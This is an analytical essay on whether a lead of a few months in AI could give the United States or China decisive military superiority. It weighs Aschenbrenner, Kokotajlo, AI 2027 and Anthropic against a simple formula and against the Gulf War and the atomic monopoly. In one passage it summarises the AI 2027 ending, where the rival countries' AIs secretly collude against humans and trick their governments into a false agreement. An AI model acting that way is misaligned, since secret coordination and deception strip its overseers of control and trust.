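# Would an AI lead of a few months give a country decisive military superiority?

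## What is the claim, and what does it take for granted?

Some AI researchers and company leaders believe that a country only a few months ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) could gain military superiority that no rival could resist. They reason that AI systems would by then be doing research themselves, so quickly that the leading country could complete decades of weapons development before anyone caught up.

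The claim is nearly always about the United States and China. The best-known version is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written weaker versions. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, US policy circles came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that human-level AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would seize lasting dominance. The military argument assumes that human-level AI will arrive suddenly, but it would work the same way if that happened in 2045.

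### The vocabulary

The *lead* is how far ahead in time one country's best AI systems are of another's. If the best Chinese system in July can do what the best American one could do in January, the American lead is six months. The *window* is the time the leader has to use a capability before the rival has it too. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, a window of four years. The lead and the window can differ greatly in length. If a rival steals the leading model in its first week, the window closes almost at once, however long the lead was.

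*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A single AGI system could take over from a software engineer, a patent lawyer and a logistics planner. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), regards such phrases as placeholders. He argues that people can't usefully discuss policy if they may credit superintelligence with any power that physics allows, so he prefers to ask what it could not do. For example, it could not predict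 the direction of an attack that a general chooses by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order goes out.

*Automated AI research* means AI systems designing and training their successors, including writing the training code, running the experiments and choosing which results to follow up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the appeal of this: many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, as long as there were chips to run them on. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which this automation makes AI progress accelerate sharply, because each generation of AI builds a better one sooner than the last did. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A few months would be a fast takeoff and thirty years a slow one.

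The *speed-up factor* is how many years of progress at the ordinary pace fit into one calendar year. For a forecasting exercise, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a world in which a year of progress at the 2018–2024 pace takes four months. That is a factor of three, so a six-month lead would be worth eighteen months of ordinary progress. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI development, gives a factor of 250 for an AI vastly better than the best human at AI research, which would make a six-month lead worth 125 years. Both factors apply to progress in AI, and tanks, sensors or missiles would not necessarily improve at a similar rate.

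*Fielding* a weapon means producing it in useful numbers and getting trained forces to use it. For a drone that has flown well on a test range, that might mean building ten thousand of them and providing crews, spare parts and a plan for their use. *Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The usual example is the missile submarine, which an attacker cannot destroy because he cannot find it. A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. For example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for managing the AI rivalry between states.

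### The argument in six steps

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and describes it in three stages: automated research gives an insurmountable lead in AI, the lead becomes a decisive advantage, and the advantage neutralises all opponents. The second stage spans research, manufacturing and military adoption, so it helps to break the argument into smaller steps.

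1. One country leads in AI by some months. What counts is the best system each side has, whether or not the public can use it.

2. Automated AI research turns those months into a large gap in capability. Forethought (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that the first systems able to automate AI development fully could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with no additional computing power. The lead itself need not grow for this to work. Suppose both countries follow the same accelerating path six months apart. The follower stays six months behind throughout, but the distance between them is whatever AI research covers in six months, and late in an intelligence explosion that could be enormous. For the lead to lengthen as well, the country in front must also move along the path faster, perhaps because it has more chips.

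3. The better AI speeds up weapons research. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers inventing day and night. A more modest case comes from Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has gained a century of progress and missile submarines may no longer be able to hide. The case is alarming, but it uses ten calendar years. Six months at the same tenfold rate would bring five years of progress.

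4. The designs become fielded forces in time. Fearon's example is a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. Somebody still has to build the factories and settle a thousand small decisions about production, and then an army has to reorganise itself around the result, which takes thousands more. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a man with his jaw wired shut in front of a feast.

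5. The rival fails to copy, counter or attack in the meantime. Copying may need no research at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that competitors could catch up by stealing the trained model, provided they were also skilled enough to use and improve it. Attack is the other worry: Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if states can see early on that a project will end in a decisive advantage, they can interfere before it gets there.

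6. The result is decisive even against a nuclear power. The leader would have to be able to fight or threaten a country like China or Russia without losing cities to nuclear retaliation.

The full argument needs all six steps to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones have held. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% a step, it is about 53%. So a person can consistently think each step likely and the conclusion unlikely. But judging each step in isolation can make the estimate too low, because a takeoff fast enough to satisfy the second step would make several of the later ones more likely.

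The steps must also all fit within the same window. If the window is six months and the weapons research takes four, two months are left for building, training and winning. The claim therefore depends heavily on speed. Katzke and Futerman make an abrupt leap in military capability one of their conditions for a decisive advantage, since with gradual gains other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made much the same point years earlier, in the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, an instalment of an online reading group. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without them.

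Hacking might let a country skip the fourth step. Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so a country whose AI had become superhumanly good at hacking might disable the other side's forces without building anything. *Situational Awareness* relies on this for the most aggressive version of its argument, in which a lead of "mere months" could be enough and the first superintelligences might win before anyone had deployed them broadly. (The same passage also mentions small drone swarms and engineered diseases, which would have to be made, though on a smaller scale than an army.) Whether hacking would be enough is unsettled even among people who take superintelligence very seriously, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it among its open research questions. The last two steps would also remain: the victim must fail to recover or hit back, and the attack must deal with any nuclear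 weapons the victim has.

### A better model, a better weapon, and getting one's way

Several steps separate a higher benchmark score from the defeat of a rival, and they are easy to overlook. Suppose an American AI system becomes the best in the world at picking faint magnetic signals out of ocean noise. The US then has a better model, which becomes a better weapon if the Navy lays thousands of sensors on the seabed, connects them to the system and learns to trust its output. Whether Beijing then gives way in a dispute over Taiwan also depends on factors such as what else Chinese forces can do and how much each side is prepared to suffer.

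Strong countries have run into the last gap before. In a post on the forum LessWrong, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States was far more powerful than its opponents and still failed to secure the governments it wanted. These wars are imperfect guides to a contest between great powers, because the United States limited what it would spend and whom it would kill. But a country with superintelligence would presumably have some similar limits, and "without unacceptable loss" is part of what most people mean by a decisive victory.

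### Military superiority and decisive strategic advantage

A *decisive advantage* is superiority great enough to defeat or coerce any rival without unacceptable loss. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a more demanding term, *decisive strategic advantage*, as an edge, in technology or otherwise, that enables its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Later writers have tried to make this more concrete. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every move that opponents could make. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the holder be able to secure the outcomes it prefers, and adds that it must be able to keep that position indefinitely.

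Company leaders usually describe something weaker. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", which on its face means being able to win battles. Mateusz treats the phrase as equivalent to Bostrom's term. There is a case for that reading, since Amodei also hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War. But even in 1991, the United States could not safely disarm Moscow. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish the two levels. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its adversaries in many ways, but nuclear deterrence stays intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" has also overturned the nuclear balance and can decide its rivals' fate.

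North Korea shows how far apart the levels can be. Fearon notes that it has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads and far more of almost everything else that armies use. By any ordinary measure this is military superiority, on a scale that nobody expects over China soon. Yet the United States cannot safely invade, because North Korea might still deliver a few nuclear weapons in reply. Decades of pressure have also failed to make the Kim government give up its weapons programme.

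Evidence about AI can likewise show military superiority without showing that it would be decisive. Proof that AI-designed drones would win the air battle over the Taiwan Strait, for example, would be good evidence of superiority, but it wouldn't show whether the winner could disarm, occupy or dictate terms to a country still able to destroy some of the winner's cities.

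## Who argues this, and how long a lead does each say is needed?

Most people who argue this and specify a length for the lead talk about years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's main claim is about a lead of one to three years, and Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Some of them also suggest that a few months could be enough, but nearly always with a hedge or a condition, usually about how fast AI would be improving by then.

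### From Bostrom to Kokotajlo

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on the speed of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the next one started, so a lead of a month or two would be plenty. If it took many years or decades, several projects would probably be going through it at once, and perhaps none would get far ahead. On this view, a lead is long enough if it is longer than the takeoff, however many months that is.

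Others thought it unrealistic that a single project would race ahead of everybody. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises their argument that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world. They expected AI to arrive more like the Industrial Revolution, with many competitors just behind the front-runner and able to combine against it. Paul Christiano described this future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted this scenario for the sake of argument and tried to show that somebody might still get a decisive advantage.

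Kokotajlo started from the claim that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. As an example, he imagined sending the Germany of 1939 back to 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of progress would take between three years and 0.3 years (less than four months), so a lead of that length should be enough. He put the chance that some single AI project would be in this position at 30% or more.

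Kokotajlo also had to explain why one project would get so far ahead. In his model, every project can use all the public ideas plus the secret ones it has found itself, so the project with the most secrets leads, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. He thought that leaks and spying would not become anywhere near ten times faster, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb.

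He sketches a possible scenario in which the leading project is a year ahead at first and six months ahead midway through, when six months would be worth 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. But at the pace in his original slogan, 10 to 100 times that of the Industrial Revolution, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years. The sketch therefore needs a pace three times faster than the slogan's.

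Kokotajlo himself found a bigger problem. In early 2021, he wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that his original argument was wrong because it confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company has 30 secret ideas and its nearest rival discovers 10 ideas a year, the company is three years ahead. Once everybody discovers ideas ten times faster, the rival can find the same 30 in about four months. The company would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

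If each project relies only on its own discoveries, the follower stays the same amount of time behind the leader as AI progress accelerates. But if most of the acceleration comes from public discoveries, which speed up both projects, the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

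He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive for anyone who managed to hold it through the acceleration. He also quoted a concession from Christiano that matters a good deal for the United States and China. Christiano agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war handily, though he doubted that a company could. He expected this to take less time as progress accelerated. So by 2021 the two disagreed mostly about small actors and were fairly close on great powers, although neither claimed that a few months would be enough at today's pace.

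### Aschenbrenner's two claims

Much like Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner starts in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) from a technological gap that decided a war and asks how quickly AI could open one as large. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. He writes that "a lead of a year or two or three on superintelligence" could be just as decisive. He counts this lead from the arrival of superintelligence, so a lead in today's chatbots is relevant only if it lasts until then.

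This first claim rests on broad advances in technology and industry. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade. He also expects robots to take over physical work, so the leader's factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks it plausible that economies would grow by tens of percent a year, and that within a decade at most the leader's economy would be far larger than those of the countries behind it.

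His confidence varies from one paragraph to the next. He qualifies the comparison with Iraq with a "could", and he grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much various frictions would slow things down. Elsewhere he says flatly that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, without significant casualties for the winner. Even that claim is about years, and he expects armed forces without superintelligence to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years".

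He makes a separate, much more cautious claim about a lead of months. If there is a rapid intelligence explosion, he writes, it is "plausible" that a lead of months could be decisive, because it could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. A few months would leave little time to build robot factories, so this claim relies on the hacking, small drone swarms and engineered diseases already mentioned. The attacker would use the drones to threaten every opposing leader and official, and their families, with instant death. The diseases could target particular ethnic groups, or the attacker could keep the only cure.

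In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had better tanks, sensors, aircraft and munitions all at once, so it could tolerate some of them performing poorly. The argument that a lead of months is enough depends on one or two tools working extremely well the first time, against a country that would have every reason to retaliate with whatever it had left.

Aschenbrenner doesn't want the United States to rely on a lead of months. With a two-month lead, he thinks, the Americans would have no margin for making their AI safe, both sides would rapidly develop weapons that repeatedly upset deterrence, and even a narrow win would probably be pyrrhic. With a two-year lead, they could slow down at critical moments and then offer China a deal once it was clear who would win. His two-month race sounds like a dangerous contest between near-equals, which is hard to square with the idea that a two-month lead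 would give a country decisive superiority.

### What a lead is worth in years of progress

A simple formula shows how far apart the two claims are. Suppose that two countries start level in weapons technology. One of them gets AI that multiplies the pace of its weapons research by *a*, the speed-up factor. The other gets equally good AI after *L* years, where *L* is the lead. During those years the leader makes *a* × *L* years' worth of ordinary progress while the follower makes only *L*. So the leader gains:

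gap = (*a* − 1) × *L*

With a speed-up factor of 10, a six-month lead produces a gap of 4.5 years, a one-year lead a gap of 9, and a three-year lead a gap of 27. The table also gives the factor at which each lead would produce a gap of 20 or 30 years, the ends of the range Aschenbrenner uses for the Gulf War.

| Lead | Gap gained at a factor of 10 | Factor needed for a 20-year gap | Factor needed for a 30-year gap |
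|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.25 years | 81 | 121 |
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 41 | 61 |
| 1 year | 9 years | 21 | 31 |
| 2 years | 18 years | 11 | 16 |
| 3 years | 27 years | 7.7 | 11 |

Aschenbrenner expects weapons research to go slightly more than 10 times as fast as usual, covering a century of progress in under a decade. At this pace, a three-year lead, the top of his range, would open a gap like the one he sees in the Gulf War, and a two-year lead would come close. A one-year lead would be too short unless weapons research went at least twice as fast as he suggests.

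For a six-month lead to be enough, the leader's weapons research would have to run about 41 to 61 times as fast as normal. At 41 times, the leader would complete a decade of research roughly every three months, starting on the first day of its lead. The claim that a lead of months is enough therefore depends on either a much faster takeoff or some tool that is decisive even though the leader's forces as a whole are only a few years more advanced. Aschenbrenner relies on both, citing a rapid intelligence explosion and a list of immediate tools.

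The formula is crude. It overstates the case for the claim that a lead of months is enough, because it treats a finished design as a fielded weapon and assumes that a factor for AI research carries over to missiles and submarines. It could also understate the case. AI might keep improving throughout the lead, in which case *a* has to be the average over the whole period, and a takeoff that began at a factor of 10 could reach a much higher average. A gap of less than 20 years can also decide some wars.

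The leader also has limited time to use its advantage, which is essentially the problem Kokotajlo noticed. Once the follower has the same AI, both countries advance at the same accelerated pace. The gap stays the same size in years of progress, but the follower can now cross it much faster. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 10, a six-month lead gains the leader 4.5 years of progress, which the follower can then cover in 0.45 years, or about five and a half months. In general, the follower never needs longer than the original lead to reach whatever the leader has just designed. So however large the technological gap becomes, a country with a six-month lead has less than six months to build and use each new weapon while its rival has nothing comparable.

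### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo went on to co-write *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario in which the leading American AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, with China only a few months behind. One of its stated takeaways is that the leading country will "by default" accumulate a decisive technological and military advantage, so that the race ends in war, a deal or effective surrender. *AI 2027* comes closer than Aschenbrenner to claiming that a lead of a few months is enough, because the lead in its scenario is that short.

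The events of *AI 2027* are less clear-cut. In August 2027, American defence officials ask whether a six-month lead might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack, but the lead at that point is two months. By then AI has made the American company's research 25 times faster and its Chinese competitor's 10 times faster, so the American company pulls ahead by another 15 months of ordinary progress every month.

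But these multipliers measure progress in algorithms, the methods used to train and run AI. The scenario assumes that about half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from added computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. Making algorithmic progress ten times faster therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

By November in the scenario, China is three months behind. The newest American AI could, with the military's help, supposedly win "a decisive victory in the arms race", and China's leader understands that AI may soon let the United States bring down his government. In the ending where the race continues, neither happens. Both countries spend 2028 building factories and robots, and by 2029 both are heavily armed with drones, interceptors and new missiles. They then agree to stop, but the agreement is a trick by the two countries'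 AIs, which have secretly decided to work together against humans. The stand-off therefore doesn't clearly show that three months would be too little. Still, the scenario describes superintelligence with a three-month lead in some detail, and the result is an arms build-up on both sides.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the Americans slow down to make their AI safe, lose their lead and slowly regain it. New robots are designed at superhuman speed, but people still have to buy equipment, convert car factories and ship the machines. The American AI estimates that it could advance civilisation by decades in a year or two. If that means 20 years of progress in two years or 30 in one, progress would be 10 to 30 times faster than normal, and a three-month lead would be worth roughly two to seven years. That is a serious advantage but well below the Gulf War range. But the same AI advises that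 racing hard would "eventually" let the United States crush China militarily, while warning that China might go to war first.

The dates also describe a fast case rather than the authors' central forecast. When the scenario came out, *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it as a story about how things could plausibly go fast. Its writer knew of nobody involved in the scenario who expected events to move that quickly. The scenario was built by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, which tends to leave out delays. Any one war, tariff or scandal is unlikely in a given month, but over a few years something of the kind will probably slow things down.

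Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that true superintelligence, if it is possible, would be a decisive strategic advantage "in the same sense as nukes". If America were on course to get it three months before China, he writes, the Chinese might have to choose between giving up and doing something drastic, such as attacking American data centres. Alexander assumes that whoever gets superintelligence can use it right away. The nuclear comparison does little to support that assumption, because the American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years and did not make the Soviet Union give in.

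### What the AI companies say

Dario Amodei first addressed the subject in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer to share the technology's benefits with countries that joined. He did not say how long the advantage would need to last.

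Amodei was more specific about the mechanism in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models close to the best American ones. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* described two possible worlds for 2026 and 2027. If China could get millions of advanced chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would. Amodei called it "unclear" whether the second world would last, but he saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead would become durable, because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems.

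Amodei's temporary lead differs from Aschenbrenner's because it comes from a chip shortage that the United States would be trying to prolong, so the rival doesn't automatically have the same AI six months later. In the formula, *L* itself might grow. The essay also contains a reason to doubt that AI alone decides the military balance. Amodei thought that if the two countries were equal in AI, China could take a commanding lead, since it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. But if industry matters that much when AI is equal, it presumably still matters when one country is a few months ahead.

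In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote of the danger of a runaway advantage. This is the same idea that AI which improves AI could put the leader too far ahead for others to catch up. It again concerns how a lead changes over time more than how long it must be at the start.

OpenAI's paper, published the following month, was more reserved. Pruet and colleagues cite *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* as works that examine how even small leads might become decisive, but they don't endorse the conclusion. They think the possibility of a decisive advantage depends on questions nobody can yet answer, including how much AI will accelerate militarily useful science and whether computing power will become a decisive national resource. They suggest, as one test, asking whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing power could make discoveries decisively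 faster. Nobody they interviewed, including former senior defence officials, expressed confidence in predicting the outcome.

In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic estimated that American systems were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It argued that tighter chip controls and measures against copying could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months, which it called "enormously advantageous". With that lead, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. At a speed-up factor of 10, the lead would amount to 9 to 18 years of progress in any field where the factor applied.

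In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are "only a few months behind", which the company describes as neck-and-neck competition. China makes up for its slightly weaker models by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and the balance of power shifts in its favour. On this account, a lead of a few months is close to no lead, and the country that is behind can still end up stronger.

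One sentence in the same piece appears to support the idea that a lead of a few months would be enough. Anthropic writes that when a model reaches a new level in autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can field the capability "in weeks, not years". This is believable for software if the drones, networks and trained crews already exist, but the software would not supply drones that a country lacked. Anthropic also expects a lead in AI to widen into a lead in other security technologies by speeding up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, but it doesn't say how long that would take. It expects a continuing contest in which a large American lead would be a powerful deterrent, and it rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

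Amodei made his most dramatic comparison a month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind "could be" like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on weapons research, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on military strategy. Read literally, the comparison implies a gap of about five centuries, and opening it in three years would require technological progress to speed up by a factor of around 168. He probably did not mean it so exactly, and technology moved slowly for much of those five centuries. Even so, his comparison assumes a three-year lead, and his company had just put the actual American lead at several months.

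## How large a technological gap has decided wars?

Aschenbrenner's figure of 20 to 30 years comes from a single war, in which the losing army was also badly led and outnumbered. The nearest historical match to a short, exclusive lead is the American monopoly on atomic bombs in the 1940s.

### The Gulf War figures

Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. According to Situational Awareness, the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. The essay attributes this to the coalition's better technology.

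The figure for coalition losses matches the usual counts, and enemy action caused only 147 of the 292 deaths. The military analyst Stephen Biddle uses a lower total of 240 in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). His figures also support the claim about Iraqi tanks, since they imply that Iraq lost about 1,850 during the six weeks of bombing before the ground war, and a single American corps destroyed up to 1,350 more.

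Aschenbrenner is less reliable on the Iraqi army. He calls it the fourth-largest in the world and says the coalition barely matched its numbers. The political scientist John Mueller ranks it sixth at best in *The Perfect Enemy* (1995). American commanders believed they faced 545,000 Iraqis, but a later study for the US Air Force found no more than 336,000 at the start of the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Semifinal Verdict* (1992) cites a congressional estimate that perhaps 183,000 remained when the ground attack began. The coalition had 795,000 troops at its peak. Aschenbrenner writes that attackers would normally need three or five times as many troops as the defenders to dislodge an entrenched army. The coalition apparently had more than four times as many in the theatre as a whole.

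Mueller also thinks only a few thousand Iraqis died. American forces buried 577 and held nearly 64,000 prisoners, of whom just five died of combat wounds. Most Iraqi soldiers seem to have deserted, hidden away from their tanks or surrendered. He attributes the rout mainly to low morale and terrible leadership.

### Biddle on skill and technology

However, Biddle estimates that the crews of at least 600 Iraqi tanks fought back. That is more tanks than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Many of the crews belonged to the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. At the Battle of 73 Easting, 9 American tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles came out of a sandstorm and hit 69 Guard vehicles in about 40 minutes.

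Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition lost so few soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. It lost fewer than one in 3,000, under a tenth of the Israeli rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Better technology could not be the whole explanation. US Marines, mostly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its newest model. At an Army training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the latest equipment usually lost mock battles against a highly skilled team using simulated Soviet-made tanks like Iraq's. Iraqi incompetence could not explain it alone either, since plenty of earlier armies had fought as badly without losing so lopsidedly.

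He answered that mistakes do far more damage when the enemy has advanced technology. The Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. This made them visible from thousands of metres away, and American shells went straight through the sand. Its forward posts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. The lack of warning would have hurt any army, but it hurt the Iraqis more because weeks of bombing had taught their crews to stay out of their tanks, and many tanks were empty when the shooting started.

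Biddle tested the idea with a computer simulation of 73 Easting, which researchers had built from a minute-by-minute reconstruction of the battle. He could correct the Iraqis' two mistakes, take away American technology or make the American advance clumsier, and then rerun the battle.

| American side | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
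| As in the real battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions | about 2 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights, no control of the air | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Full technology, badly spread-out formation | Poor positions, no warning | more than 25 |

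When both Iraqi mistakes were corrected in the simulation, the Americans lost over 70% of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis. A defender facing technology as good as the coalition's had to do almost everything right. In the corrected runs, the Iraqis also had American levels of skill in every other respect.

So Biddle's analysis is reassuring for China only if its forces are very good, and nobody knows whether they are, because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Its military has at least studied the Gulf War. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) lists lessons from a Chinese military encyclopedia, including control of the electromagnetic spectrum, deception and logistics, but not the superior training that helped the coalition win.

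Four analysts disputed Biddle's account, and he answered them in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Daryl Press argued that either better technology or better skill was enough on its own for a rout. He pointed to the battles at Burqan, where poorly equipped Marines beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired from close range and still lost badly. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored only between 4 and 11 hits, though they still knocked out four American tanks. Biddle therefore considered the battle weak evidence of how American tanks would fare against good gunners.

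Thomas Keaney stressed air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited the coalition's better picture of the battlefield, and complained that Biddle had built a theory of war on a simulation of one brief engagement. Biddle pointed out that the simulation took up only eight of his forty pages. But it is his only evidence of what would have happened if the Iraqis had fought well with the same weapons on the same ground, so his exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

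Press was mostly explaining why the coalition won so heavily, and Biddle why it lost so few soldiers. Both questions matter for AI, since a victory counts as decisive here only if the winner can bear the losses. Biddle also suspected that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment. If so, the war is weak evidence that the coalition needed its lead of 20 to 30 years. But he had no doubt that a gross technological disadvantage, such as being a century behind in weapons development, would cripple any army.

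Superintelligence could also provide the skill. If AI plans the attack and flies the drones, the leader gets both better weapons and better soldiering, the combination Biddle thought so deadly. But the follower would also have good AI, and some of the most useful improvements are simple, such as digging tanks into the ground, which takes a bulldozer and some discipline.

### The atomic monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The bomb seemed decisive at first, as Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, points out that the circumstances made the bomb look more effective than it was. Japan was already close to defeat and had no means of responding, and the Soviet Union was entering the war against it.

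The United States had few atomic bombs to use against the Soviet Union. In September 1945, American air planners asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. In the spring of 1947, the country probably had parts for seven bombs and no complete ones, and in 1948 it still had fewer than 100. According to another article on Weapons and Warfare, each bomb weighed over five tons and took a trained crew almost a day to assemble.

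Getting the bombs to their targets was also hard. American bombers could reach Moscow only from bases in Britain or farther east, according to the military website Sandboxx. The B-36, which could reach it from America, entered service in June 1948 but wasn't fully operational until 1951. And the Soviet army was large enough to threaten Western Europe even if America bombed Soviet cities.

The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to demand much. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms that would have prevented a Soviet bomb, and Moscow refused. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin that summer, President Truman supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain, and Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. Soviet leaders seem to have feared the bomb, so the monopoly probably made them more careful,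 but it did not get them out of Eastern Europe or stop their bomb programme.

The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in America after 1945 and influenced military planning, but that leaders tended to be cryptic about it because it conflicted with a powerful American ideal of never striking first. In his book *Nuclear Monopoly*, quoted in a forum discussion called *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*, George Quester noticed that the people who most feared Soviet intentions were also the most reluctant to threaten war before America had more bombs, because they thought Stalin might accept the loss of a city or two.

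But waiting for a bigger arsenal is risky if the rival may catch up first, and the Americans didn't know how long they had. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes the great effort to predict when other countries would get the bomb. The Soviet test still surprised everyone, including those whose forecasts had been basically right.

People who expect an AI lead to be decisive can reasonably answer that the US nuclear monopoly was a poor test, because the United States had few bombs and did not want to use them. A similar shortage would not limit hacking, which needs no factories. But with drones or missile interceptors, the leader would have an excellent design and very few weapons, as the United States did in 1947.

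In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that people at AI companies talk openly of building superintelligence first and then beating China. He argued that strong norms restrain countries from using nuclear weapons, but nothing similar restrains them from using superintelligence against their neighbours. The norm against nuclear weapons was weak in 1945, however, when the United States had just used two. According to Gentile, Americans held back because they were reluctant to start a war, and that reluctance would apply to an attack with any weapon.

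By the formula given earlier, a six-month AI lead at ten times the usual pace is worth 4.5 years of progress, about as long as the American head start during the monopoly. But the Americans had more than four calendar years to build and deploy what they had invented, and it was not enough. A country with a six-month lead would have about an eighth of that time.

### Imagining a 20-year lead

In 2020, Kokotajlo listed the weapons he thought would matter in a conventional war around 2040, to picture what a 20-year lead would look like. He called this gap "small" because AI could create it by doing only what human engineers could do in two decades. He still thought it might let a small group conquer the world, as the conquistadors had conquered large parts of the Americas. But he considered persuasion and politics a much more likely route to power than war.

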